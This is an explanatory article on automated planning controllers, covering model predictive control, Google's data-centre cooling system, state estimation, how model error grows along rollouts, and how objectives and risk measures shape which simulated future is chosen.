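# Automated decision systems that plan without people: how they simulate futures, choose an optimum and depend on what was modelled

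## What is a fully automated decision system that plans ahead?

A fully automated decision system that plans ahead is a computer program that chooses actions by simulating their consequences, then carries them out without a person's approval. It uses a mathematical description of how a situation changes over time to calculate what each available course of action would lead to. It scores each simulated future and takes the course of action with the best score. Companies use such programs to run oil refineries, cool data centres and trade stored electricity.

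"Fully automated" means only that no person approves each decision. People still choose the program's goal, set limits it may not cross, and can usually switch it off. The program finds the best choice within its simulation. Whether that is also a good choice in the refinery or the data centre depends on what people included in the simulation and what they left out.

### The planning cycle

For example, a controller might run a battery connected to the electricity grid. The battery starts empty and can store up to 2 megawatt-hours (MWh). Each hour, the controller can buy 1 MWh, sell 1 MWh or wait, and the battery loses no energy. The controller's price forecast for the next four hours is 30, 20, 50 and 80 euros per MWh.

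The system starts the cycle by measuring the *state*, the list of quantities that the model uses to describe the situation at one moment. Warren Powell, a retired researcher on decision models, complains that even leading theorists struggle to define the term. In *What is a decision?*, Powell (2026) accepts a definition from textbooks on control, that the state is everything one needs to know now to model the system from now on. For the battery, that means the charge and the current price, since the charge alone does not determine what a sale would earn.

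Next comes the simulation. A *dynamic model* is a rule that gives the next state from the present state, the decision taken and outside influences. For the charge, the rule is one line:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ

where x is the charge in hour t and a is the decision: +1 for buying, −1 for selling, 0 for waiting. The price follows no such rule, because nothing the controller does moves it. An outside influence that the system does not control is a *disturbance*, and the controller has to work from a forecast of it.

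A *plan* is a sequence of decisions, one for each time step. The number of steps that the system simulates is the *horizon*, which is four for the battery. Three choices in each of four hours make 81 plans, but most of them break a *constraint*, a limit that a plan must respect whatever its score. The charge cannot fall below 0 or rise above 2, and only 29 plans stay within those limits. Applying the dynamic model to one of them, step after step, produces a *rollout*, a single simulated future. This is the rollout for buying twice and then selling twice:

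| Hour | Expected price | Decision | Charge afterwards | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | buy | 1 MWh | −30 |
| 2 | 20 | buy | 2 MWh | −50 |
| 3 | 50 | sell | 1 MWh | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | sell | 0 MWh | +80 |

The *objective* is the formula that gives each simulated future a single score. For the battery, it is the money earned, −(p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + p₄a₄), where p is the price. The plan in the table, buying twice and selling twice, scores 80. Buying once at 20 and selling once at 80 scores 60, and no other permitted plan reaches 80. The plan in the table is therefore the *optimum*, the best-scoring plan among those considered, according to the model and the objective. A computer can try all the battery's plans one by one, but larger problems need more efficient search methods.

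The controller now carries out only the first decision, buying 1 MWh at 30, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this routine *model predictive control*. It can help when a forecast is wrong. Suppose the price in the second hour is 60 instead of the predicted 20. The gap of 40 is *model error*, the difference between what the model predicts and what happens. If the controller stuck to the old plan, it would buy at 60 and end the day with 40 euros. Instead, it makes a new plan with 1 MWh in the battery and prices of 60, 50 and 80 ahead. It sells at 60, buys back at 50, sells again at 80 and ends with 60 euros.

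Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, built a controller of this kind at Google for the floor of a large data centre, where dozens of units blow cooled air towards the servers. The state consists mainly of air temperatures and pressure differences. The decisions are the fan speed and water-valve opening of each unit. The main disturbances are the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. Every 30 seconds the controller optimises a whole trajectory of about 1,200 numbers, carries out the first step and starts again. As in the battery example, it replans at every step to react to changed disturbances and to compensate for model error.

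The mathematics dates from the 1950s. Richard Bellman, at the RAND Corporation, developed dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the last one. Later in the decade, Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow helped found optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a system that changes over time. Model predictive control began in industry in the 1970s, when engineers at Shell and a French group around Jacques Richalet started using it to run refinery equipment. It spread through refineries and chemical plants in the 1980s.

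### Scoring, rules and planning

Much of what people call automated decision-making involves no planning. For example, a lender's credit-scoring program may refuse a loan without human involvement by estimating how likely the applicant is to repay and comparing that estimate with a cut-off. It does not simulate how the applicant's finances would develop with the full loan, half of it or none, and then choose the best outcome. Powell distinguishes such labelling from decisions to buy, sell or move resources.

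A system that follows fixed rules can also act without people. Suppose the battery's owner programs it to buy below 25 euros and sell above 60. At the expected prices, this rule earns 60 euros because it doesn't buy at 30 or sell at 50. A rule with a single threshold of 40 would have earned the full 80, but the owner would have had to choose 40 before seeing the day's prices. The planning controller buys at 30 because its simulation includes later hours at 50 and 80.

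Some rules are the product of planning. An engineer can run all the simulations beforehand, work out the best decision for every possible state and store the answers as a *policy*, which is a rule, computed or learned in advance, that gives a decision for each state. In operation a policy looks like any other rule, but it still reflects the model used to plan it, including any mistakes in that model.

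Published definitions do not always match this one. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) usefully separates expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists, from decision support systems, which help a person choose, and automated systems, which decide without human intervention. But it also ties automated systems to machine learning, although the battery controller decides alone without learning anything. The paper cites another definition that covers almost any software with a part in government decisions, even if it only assists an official.

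### Advice, supervision and speed

The same calculation can be used to advise a person or to act automatically. If the battery program displays "buy 1 MWh" and a trader places the order, the program has only given advice. If the program places the order itself while the trader watches, the decision is fully automated but supervised. With an hour between decisions, a trader who is watching has plenty of time to step in before much goes wrong.

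When a system plans too quickly for people to check each decision, they can only review the results. The server-floor controller that Lazic and colleagues built makes 2,880 plans a day. An operator could notice the room getting warm and switch the controller off, but could hardly check a plan of 1,200 numbers before the next one replaced it. How much protection reviewing results gives depends on how quickly somebody notices a bad decision compared with how quickly it does damage.

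### Google's cooling system, 2016 to 2018

Google has described two stages of one system, which first gave advice and later acted automatically. Evans and Gao (2016) explained the advisory stage in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used data that thousands of sensors had already collected in a data centre to train a group of neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the energy a building uses to the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could simulate a recommended action and check that it would not push the building past its operating limits.

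In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This lowered the building's total energy overhead by 15%, since that total also includes electrical losses and other overheads unrelated to cooling.

Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They told the developers that they had learned some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether similar savings were possible without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) presents the automatic version as the answer to that request.

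Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the program picked the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. It sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out. A person approving each set of actions would have had to review 288 a day.

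Google built in eight safety mechanisms. One of them dealt with uncertainty: for each of billions of possible actions the program calculated how confident it was that the action was good, and it dropped those with low confidence. Google's announcement gives no formula, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, published one for a similar program that DeepMind and Google later tried in two commercial buildings. Several networks of the same design, each with different random starting values, predict (for instance) the highest temperature that would follow an action. The program keeps the action only if

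μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between the networks, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. An action can therefore fail the test even though its average prediction is safe, because the networks disagree about it.

Unlike the battery example, that later program predicts average energy use over a whole look-ahead period in a single calculation, instead of moving the state forward step by step as a rollout would. Google's description of the 2018 system matches this. The later program and the server-floor controller both compare predicted futures, but the controller is more like the battery example.

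Actions that passed the confidence test were then checked twice. The program compared them with a list of safety constraints that the operators had written, and the local control system then tested them against its own constraints. Operators could exit AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. Google also limited the program to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result.

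Gasparik and colleagues report that the improvement over the period before AI control grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, which they attribute to having more data. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, was struck that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

Changes in weather or workload over the nine months could account for part of the rise, because Google measured it in energy used per unit of cooling delivered, against a historical baseline. Luo and colleagues found in their trials that savings were larger when it was cold outside and the cooling load was low. The drop from 40% in 2016 to 30% in 2018 does not mean that automation made the results worse, because the earlier figure measured total cooling energy in a live test.

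### Automated cooling in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether the 2018 system still runs. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a web page with figures for 2025, gives an average PUE of 1.09 across the company's data centres, compared with 1.54 in an industry survey, but does not mention cooling run by AI. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google's efficiency and cooling in terms of chips, software and the choice between water and air.

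Jim Gao, a co-author of both Google announcements, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. According to Phaidra's product page *Liquid Cooling Agent*, its autonomous controller for liquid-cooled AI chips cut temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C in tests with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital, and shortened the control delay from minutes to seconds. These are the company's own claims, but if the delay is right, the controller acts faster than a person could review its decisions. A learned controller in another working data centre saved 14–21% of energy, according to the literature review in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

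Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such percentages are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to an operator's own site. Google's 40%, now ten years old, is still the industry's best-known benchmark. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers who build good forecasting models tend to publish the models' accuracy but rarely measure how much energy the resulting decisions save.

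## How does the system simulate what a decision would lead to?

The battery's one-line rule, which adds each purchase to the charge, is a special case of an equation that control engineers use for almost any system that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here t counts the time steps, x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the decision at that step (the battery's a) and w(t) is the disturbance. The function f is the dynamic model. For the battery, the state is a pair, the charge c and the current price p, and the disturbance is the next hour's price. That gives

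f((c, p), u, w) = (c + u, w)

The decision changes the charge, and the disturbance replaces the price. In a rollout, the program feeds each result back into the function f, so from the second step onwards it works from its own predictions.

The state often has to include more than the quantity of interest. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an object that obeys Newton's second law. Its state includes velocity as well as position, because a ball at a given height may be rising or falling.

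Physical laws usually give a rate of change instead of the next state, so the program has to add up the change over each time step. *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation* (2026), which models the sideways motion of cars, does this with the Runge–Kutta method. The program holds the input constant during each step, calculates the rate of change at four points and takes a weighted average.

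The decision u has to include everything the system does during the step. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) rebuilt a *world model*, a dynamic model that a neural network learns from data. Singh's model predicts how a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. Each step covers five movements of the dot, but the first version received only one of them as input. The resulting error was about twice the distance the dot typically moved in a step, and training stalled. After Singh corrected this and three other mistakes in preparing the data, the prediction error fell to a thirty-sixth of its earlier level.

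### Estimating the present state

Every rollout starts from the present state, which the system rarely measures exactly or completely. Engineers describe the sensors with a second equation:

y = h(x) + v

where y is the measurement, h describes how the sensors respond to the state and v is measurement noise. A satellite receiver on a drone, for example, may report position with an error of a few metres and give no reading of the drone's tilt.

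The standard way to recover the state is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It alternates between predicting the state with the dynamic model and correcting the prediction with a measurement. Suppose the battery's charge meter is noisy and a purchase adds slightly more or less than 1 MWh. After one purchase the model predicts a charge of 1.0 MWh, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 0.1. The meter reads 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction

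K = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

so the new estimate is 1.0 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 1.04 MWh. Its standard deviation is about 0.09, smaller than that of either the prediction or the meter. The next purchase adds uncertainty again, and the next reading removes some of it.

The filter can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, if the model links them to something a sensor does measure. If a drone is further ahead than the model predicted, it was probably flying faster than the model assumed, so the filter raises its estimates of both position and speed. When f and h are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, no other method has a smaller average squared error. For other systems, engineers use variants such as the extended Kalman filter, which replaces a curved relationship with a straight line near the current estimate.

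Moving horizon estimation instead works on a window of recent measurements. The program searches for the sequence of past states that explains them with the least disturbance and the least sensor noise. For a single quantity, it minimises

arrival cost + Σ (ω²/q + ν²/r)

over the last N steps. Here ω is the disturbance needed to get from one estimated state to the next, ν is the gap between a measurement and the estimated state, and q and r are the usual sizes (variances) of the two. The *arrival cost* stands in for everything measured before the window began. *Moving Horizon Estimation for Quadrotors* (2026) contrasts this with using every measurement since the start, a problem that grows with each new reading. A poor first guess can still cause trouble: one version of the method produced periodic spikes in the estimates.

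With a suitable arrival cost, moving horizon estimation and a Kalman filter can give the same answer for a linear system with bell-curve noise and no limits on the state. One reason *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation* gives for preferring moving horizon estimation is that it can enforce physical limits directly. A Kalman filter might put the battery's charge at 2.04 MWh, above its 2 MWh capacity, whereas moving horizon estimation can rule out such values. However, moving horizon estimation needs more computation at every step.

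*Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) combines moving horizon estimation with a planning controller for a race car. In each cycle, one optimisation estimates the car's current state from recent sensor data, and another plans its path ahead. Both use the same model of the car, so a mistake in that model can distort both the simulation and the estimated state it starts from.

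### One future, many futures or a tree

The program also needs values for disturbances that have not happened yet. So far the battery controller has used a single forecast, with a price of 80 in the last hour. Suppose the last price will in fact be either 150 or 10, with equal probability. The average is still 80, but the simulated earnings now depend on which price comes up:

| Plan | Last price 80 | Last price 150 | Last price 10 |
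|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 30 and 20, sell at 50 and in the last hour | 80 | 150 | 10 |
| Buy at 20, sell in the last hour | 60 | 130 | −10 |
| Buy at 20, sell at 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Simulating one best-guess future takes little computation because each plan needs only one rollout. In this example it also gives the correct average earnings for every plan, since earnings rise in a straight line with the price. But it does not show that the second plan can lose money and the third cannot. How much that matters depends on the objective, which the next section covers.

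A result in control theory called *certainty equivalence* shows that planning with the average disturbance leads to the same decision as planning with the full range of disturbances if the model is linear, the objective is quadratic and the disturbances add to the state. The result generally doesn't hold when the state has to stay within limits. A server room that will reach 26°C on average may still pass a limit of 27°C in a third of the possible futures.

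To account for disturbances, the program runs many rollouts, drawing the disturbances in each one at random from their estimated probabilities. It then computes the spread of outcomes as well as the average. The average is approximate. Earnings from the first plan have a standard deviation of 70 euros, so an average over 100 rollouts is typically off by about 7 euros. Reducing that error to 0.7 euros takes 10,000 rollouts.

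Reusing the same random prices for every plan makes comparisons much more precise. The first plan earns exactly 20 euros more than the second whether the last price is 150 or 10, so a single shared draw reveals the difference. If each plan had its own 100 random prices, the measured difference would typically be off by about 10 euros. A related technique is to run rollouts in pairs, where the second uses the same random draws as the first with their signs flipped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where a program was learning how much to produce. Pairing the rollouts cut the variance by a factor of 19 in the program's estimate of how to adjust its rule, without extra computation.

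A *scenario tree* also represents when the controller will get information about which future it is in. Suppose a weather report before the third hour will reveal whether the last price is 150 or 10. The tree has one path for the first two hours and then splits into two branches, and the plan can differ between them. The controller can buy at 20, then wait to sell at 150 on one branch, earning 130, or sell at 50 on the other, earning 30. Each of the two fixed plans that buy only at 20 earns less on one of the branches.

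On the trunk, however, there can be only one decision for each hour. The best plan is to buy in the first hour if the last price will be 150, but to wait if it will be 10. The controller has to choose before the report arrives. Planning separately for each future would leave out this constraint.

Trees get large quickly, with two possible prices in each of 24 hours making almost 17 million branches. The method in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* explores only a random sample of the possible next states at each split, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. The paper includes a proof that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

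### How errors grow along a rollout

Random rollouts and trees allow for uncertainty about w, but not for mistakes in the model f. If f is wrong, 10,000 rollouts will all contain the same mistake.

Suppose a quantity grows by 10% a step, but the model uses a growth rate of 8%. Starting from 100, the true value after one step is 110 and the prediction is 108, which is 1.8% too low. In the second step, the existing gap of 2 grows by 10% to 2.2, and the low growth rate adds another 2% of 108, or 2.16, making the gap 4.36. After twenty steps, the true value is 673 and the prediction is 466, which is 31% too low.

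Errors do not always grow like this. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and one step of the model can stretch the difference between two states by a factor of at most L. The new error is then at most L times the old one plus ε. Repeating this for K steps gives

error after K steps ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

The result depends heavily on L:

| L | Limit after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
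|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ε | 4.1ε | 8.8ε |
| 1 | ε | 5ε | 20ε |
| 1.1 | ε | 6.1ε | 57.3ε |

An error in the predicted state is multiplied by up to L at each step. A room that settles towards the temperature of its air supply has an L below 1, because an early error fades. In a battery, a charging error stays in the total, so L is 1. For larger values of L, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the accumulated error over H steps as roughly εLᴴ/(L−1), where ε is the error the model adds at each step. An error in the estimated starting state can also grow by up to a factor of Lᴴ, which is 6.7 over twenty steps when L is 1.1.

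Physical contact is especially hard to simulate over many steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists mistimed contact among the small errors that can lead a rollout into physically impossible states. If a simulated robot hand closes a moment too early, it may miss an object that the real hand would have caught, and every later step in the simulation will be wrong.

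Errors in the state also affect the score, which usually adds up results from every step. If the state is off by ε after one step, 2ε after two, and so on up to 20ε after twenty, the errors total 210ε. An error of ε in the scoring formula at each step totals only 20ε. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves an upper bound with the same pattern, where the effect of state errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the effect of scoring errors grows in proportion to the number of steps.

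Researchers can measure how much of the error comes from feeding predictions back into the model. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of world models for quadrotor drones, divides the model's error when it receives its own predictions by its error when it receives the true state at every step. A ratio above 1 means that the feedback adds error.

A model that is accurate over one step may still be poor for planning. Joyjeet Singh compared three trained versions of the two-room model. The least accurate had seven times the one-step error of the most accurate. When the goal was 25 video frames ahead, more accurate models reached it more often. When it was 100 frames ahead, the least accurate model reached it in 80% of trials and the other two in 14% and 26%. On average, those two finished further from the goal than a dot moving at random. This is a good reason to test a model over the horizon it will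 be used for, though three models and one simple task are not enough to show that accuracy hurts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, suggest one explanation for such failures. The planner searches for a future that is close to the goal in the network's internal coordinates, but a state that is close in those coordinates may be impossible to reach in the time available. They trained the same kind of model on rollouts of several steps and also taught it which states can be reached in a given number of steps. Together, the two changes raised the success rate from 52.8% to 83.6% in a task with a wall in the way.

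### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved how accurate a model must be for its simulated scores to be trustworthy. Their *simulation lemma* concerns a system with N possible states, each with a payoff of at most Rmax, in which each decision leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The score is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps ahead and the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes later payoffs count for less.

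Suppose that every payoff and every transition probability in the model is within α of its true value. The lemma guarantees that the model's score for any policy is within ε of the true score if α is no larger than the order of

(ε / (N × T × G))²

Here T is a horizon long enough for later payoffs to be negligible, at least (1/(1−γ)) × log(Rmax/(ε(1−γ))), and G is the largest possible total payoff over T steps. The lemma does not specify the constant, but its proof requires 3√α × N × T × G ≤ ε/4, so α can be at most (ε/(12 × N × T × G))².

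Under these requirements, with 100 states, a horizon of 20 steps, payoffs of up to 1 per step and a tolerated error of 1 in the total payoff, every probability would have to be correct to about four parts in a trillion. Kearns and Singh wanted to prove that the amount of experience a learning program needs grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of states, and were not trying to find the least accuracy that would suffice. They also assumed that the program could observe the state exactly, which they acknowledged may be impractical.

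Researchers now usually state the lemma in a different form. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for payoffs between 0 and 1:

error in the score ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

where ε_R is the largest error in the expected payoff for one step. To get ε_T, take the differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state, ignore their signs and add them up; ε_T is the largest such total. For payoffs of up to Rmax, the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) multiplies the second term by Rmax.

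The second term contains 1/(1−γ) twice. One factor is there because a single wrong transition can put the simulation in a state where the whole remaining future is worth less, and that future can be worth up to 1/(1−γ). The other is there because the model can make such an error at every step. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson gives an exact formula for the error in which the two factors appear separately:

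Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Q and Q̂ are the true and simulated scores, and P and P̂ are the true and modelled transition probabilities. V is the true value of the future from each state. The inverse matrix adds up the errors over all later steps.

At a discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1−γ) is 100 and its square is 10,000. A reward error (ε_R) of 0.01 can change the score by at most 1 out of a possible 100, while a transition error (ε_T) of 0.01 can change it by up to 49.5. Lobel and Parr note that when the system uses the model to choose a policy, that policy can fall short of the best one by twice the limit, because the model's score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

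The formula also overstates the worst case. Its usual proof allows the model to misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. With an ε_T of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a possible error of 495, although no score can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr derived a limit that no proof could improve:

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

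If the payoffs are correct, this gives 83 instead of 495, and 33 instead of 49.5 when ε_T is 0.01.

Even the improved limit is reached in an unusual system, with one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives none. The model includes a chance at each step of moving from the first state to the second and staying there, but the real system never leaves the first. In most systems, some errors cancel out, many involve mistaking one state for another of similar value, and later decisions can often repair the damage.

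Rawat compared the lemma with measured errors in a small problem about when to replace an engine. With 25 observations of each combination of state and decision, the average error in the score was 0.50, while the lemma's limit was 14.0. With 5,000 observations, the error was 0.036 and the limit was 1.02. Rawat's version of the formula lacks the factor of ½, but even half the limit is 14 times the measured error. All 1,600 models led to the correct replacement policy. The problem was easy because there were only four combinations to learn, and chance affected just one of them.

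Part of the gap arises because the usual lemma uses the model's largest error, even if that error occurs in a state the system rarely visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version that averages the transition errors over the states and decisions that a given policy leads to. Another version, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), measures the error on the data used to train the model, so it includes an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced those data.

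## How does it score one simulated future against another?

The battery's objective adds up the money earned in each hour. Most planning systems use a longer version of the same formula:

J = Σ γᵗ r(x(t), u(t)) + γᴴ V(x(H))

The sum runs over the H steps of the horizon, from t = 0 to H − 1. The *reward* for one step is r, which for the battery is the money earned or spent in that hour, and γ is the discount factor from the simulation lemma. V is the *terminal value*, an estimate of the reward still to come after the horizon, given the state at its end. Many engineers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only reverses the signs.

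The terminal value matters most when the horizon is short. Suppose the battery controller simulated only the first two hours, at prices of 30 and 20. With no terminal value, it would not buy at 30, because electricity left in the battery at the end would add nothing to the score. In the next two hours, at prices of 50 and 80, the controller could earn at most 30 euros if it started with an empty battery, 80 with 1 MWh stored and 130 with 2 MWh. If it uses these figures as terminal values, buying twice scores −50 + 130 = 80, the same as in the four-hour simulation.

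A real system has to estimate such values. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that plans over such a short horizon that it brakes too late to stop before an obstacle. Besides using a terminal value, engineers can restrict the states in which a plan may end, for instance to those from which the car can still stop.

The discount factor keeps the total finite when the planning horizon is infinite, and engineers usually set it close to 1. Even then, damage that develops slowly can count for almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a loss of 1 million euros thirty days ahead counts as about 720 euros.

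### Limits, penalties and weights

The battery's capacity is a *hard constraint*: the program discards any plan that breaks it. A *soft constraint* only makes a plan's score worse. If ℓ(t) is the ordinary cost of a step and c(t) is the size of the violation, such as the number of degrees above a temperature limit, the two versions are

hard: minimise Σ ℓ(t), subject to c(t) = 0 at every step

soft: minimise Σ [ℓ(t) + w c(t)]

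where the weight w is the price of a violation.

Suppose the battery's owner wants 1 MWh left at the end for emergencies. The best plan that does this buys at 30 and 20 and sells once at 80, which earns 30 euros instead of 80. If the owner makes the reserve a soft constraint with a weight below 50, the controller sells the reserve and incurs the penalty. With any weight above 50, it keeps the reserve, so weights of 51 and 5,000 produce the same plan.

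Engineers call a penalty *exact* if it makes the program keep to the constraint whenever it can. The standard reference is Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. A penalty that rises in proportion to the violation is exact if its weight is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the controller could gain by breaking the constraint, so it changes with the prices. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) describes a driving controller whose other weights always add up to 1, so that one fixed penalty stays high enough in practice.

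Hard constraints can leave the program with no permitted plan. This can happen when a disturbance or a poor state estimate puts the system outside its limits before planning starts. The controller then has no decision to send, and a backup has to take over. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) softens the limits for this reason.

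When there are several soft constraints, the weights also determine which one the controller breaks. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) includes a simulation in which a pedestrian's position suddenly changes by a metre, and the controller can no longer keep both acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) within their limits. It mainly broke the jerk limit when the weights were 10 on jerk and 1,500 on acceleration, and the acceleration limit when they were 100,000 on jerk and 10 on acceleration.

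Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such choices matter in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump. They compared model predictive control with two controllers that had learned policies by trial and error, using twelve weights on discomfort. At the largest weight, the three controllers' energy use differed by at most 2%. Replacing the soft constraint with a hard one changed energy use by 7–33%. The "hard" constraint was itself a very large weight, because the house sometimes started outside its comfort range and had no cooling. At high weights, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold.

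That result comes from one simulated house, and other systems are less sensitive to how the terms are weighted. *Driving is a Game* (2025) scores simulated driving on collisions, progress and comfort. Changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance, but removing a term made it noticeably worse.

### Scoring an uncertain future

When the last price may be either 150 or 10, each battery plan has two possible scores, and the program needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule is the *expected value*, which weights the score Jᵢ in each future by that future's probability pᵢ:

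E[J] = Σ pᵢ Jᵢ

A more cautious rule uses only the *worst case*, min Jᵢ. The two rules give these scores when the two prices are equally likely:

| Plan | Last price 150 | Last price 10 | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cycle: buy at 30 and 20, sell at 50 and in the last hour | 150 | 10 | **80** | 10 |
| One-cycle: buy at 20, sell in the last hour | 130 | −10 | 60 | −10 |
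| Early sale: buy at 20, sell at 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | **30** |

Given the same simulations, a system that scores plans by expected value chooses the two-cycle plan, while one that scores them by their worst case chooses the early sale. Expected value suits an owner who trades every day, because good and bad days average out and the two-cycle plan earns 50 euros a day more. Scoring by the worst case makes more sense if a single bad result could ruin the owner. But this method ignores probability, so the system would still choose the early sale if the chance of the low price were one in a million.

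The expected value needs probabilities, which may themselves be wrong. *Distributionally robust* planning considers a whole set 𝒫 of possible probability distributions and chooses the plan with the best guaranteed average:

maximise, over plans, the minimum of E_P[J] over all P in 𝒫

*Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) builds that set around an estimate from data. If the battery's owner knows only that the chance of the high price is between 30% and 70%, the two-cycle plan averages at least 52 euros and still scores best. The early sale scores higher only if that chance is below one in seven.

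A *chance constraint* limits how often something bad may happen:

P(violation) ≤ δ

If the owner accepts at most a 10% chance of losing money, the two-cycle plan is allowed but the one-cycle plan is not, because it loses money half the time. If the owner instead wants a 90% chance of earning at least 20 euros, only the early sale qualifies. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its size, so a loss of 10 euros counts the same as a loss of 10,000.

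*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does take severity into account. It is the average result in the worst fraction α of futures. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the standard formula for a loss L, which for the battery is −J:

CVaR_α(L) = min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / α }

When α is 100%, this is the expected loss. As α shrinks, it approaches the worst case. When α is 75%, the battery controller averages all the futures with a price of 10 and half of those with a price of 150. The two-cycle plan then earns 57 euros on average, compared with 37 for the one-cycle plan and 30 for the early sale. The early sale becomes the best plan once α falls below about 58%.

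To estimate CVaR from 100 rollouts with an α of 5%, the program averages the five largest losses. An average of only five losses is noisy, so guarding against rare events requires many more simulations. A limit on CVaR can also replace a chance constraint, because if the average loss in the worst 5% of futures is within the limit, the loss can exceed that limit in at most 5% of all futures.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* against treating these rules as interchangeable. A limit on the average violation allows rare, severe ones. If 99 runs have no violation and one has a violation of 100 degree-hours, the average is 1 degree-hour.

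Adding up the costs of each step can also hide harm. In *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026) plan backup generation for a grid with offshore wind. In their basic objective, a megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs 30 times as much as generating one. They argue that raising this penalty would not fully capture rare extreme costs, or the greater harm to consumers when power cuts follow one another. A sum of hourly costs is the same whether two hours without power are consecutive or months apart. They therefore add conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst cases, and, separately, ways to prevent consecutive cuts.

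### What the objective leaves out

Charging and discharging wear out a battery, but the objective has so far ignored this. Suppose wear costs 25 euros per MWh sold, and the last price is 80, as in the original forecast:

| Plan | Trading income | Wear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cycle | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| One-cycle | 60 | 25 | **35** |
| Early sale | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The one-cycle plan is now the optimum. Even with perfect price forecasts, a controller without the wear term would choose the two-cycle plan and record a gain of 80 euros, although the owner would gain only 30. The second cycle buys at 30 euros per MWh and sells at 50, so it loses money whenever wear costs more than 20 euros per MWh.

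The program gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. *OptArgus* (2026), which classifies the mistakes that language models make when they write optimisation problems, gives a staffing example. If the objective includes wages and hiring costs but omits the cost of firing people, the program treats layoffs as free and may repeatedly fire and rehire workers to adjust capacity.

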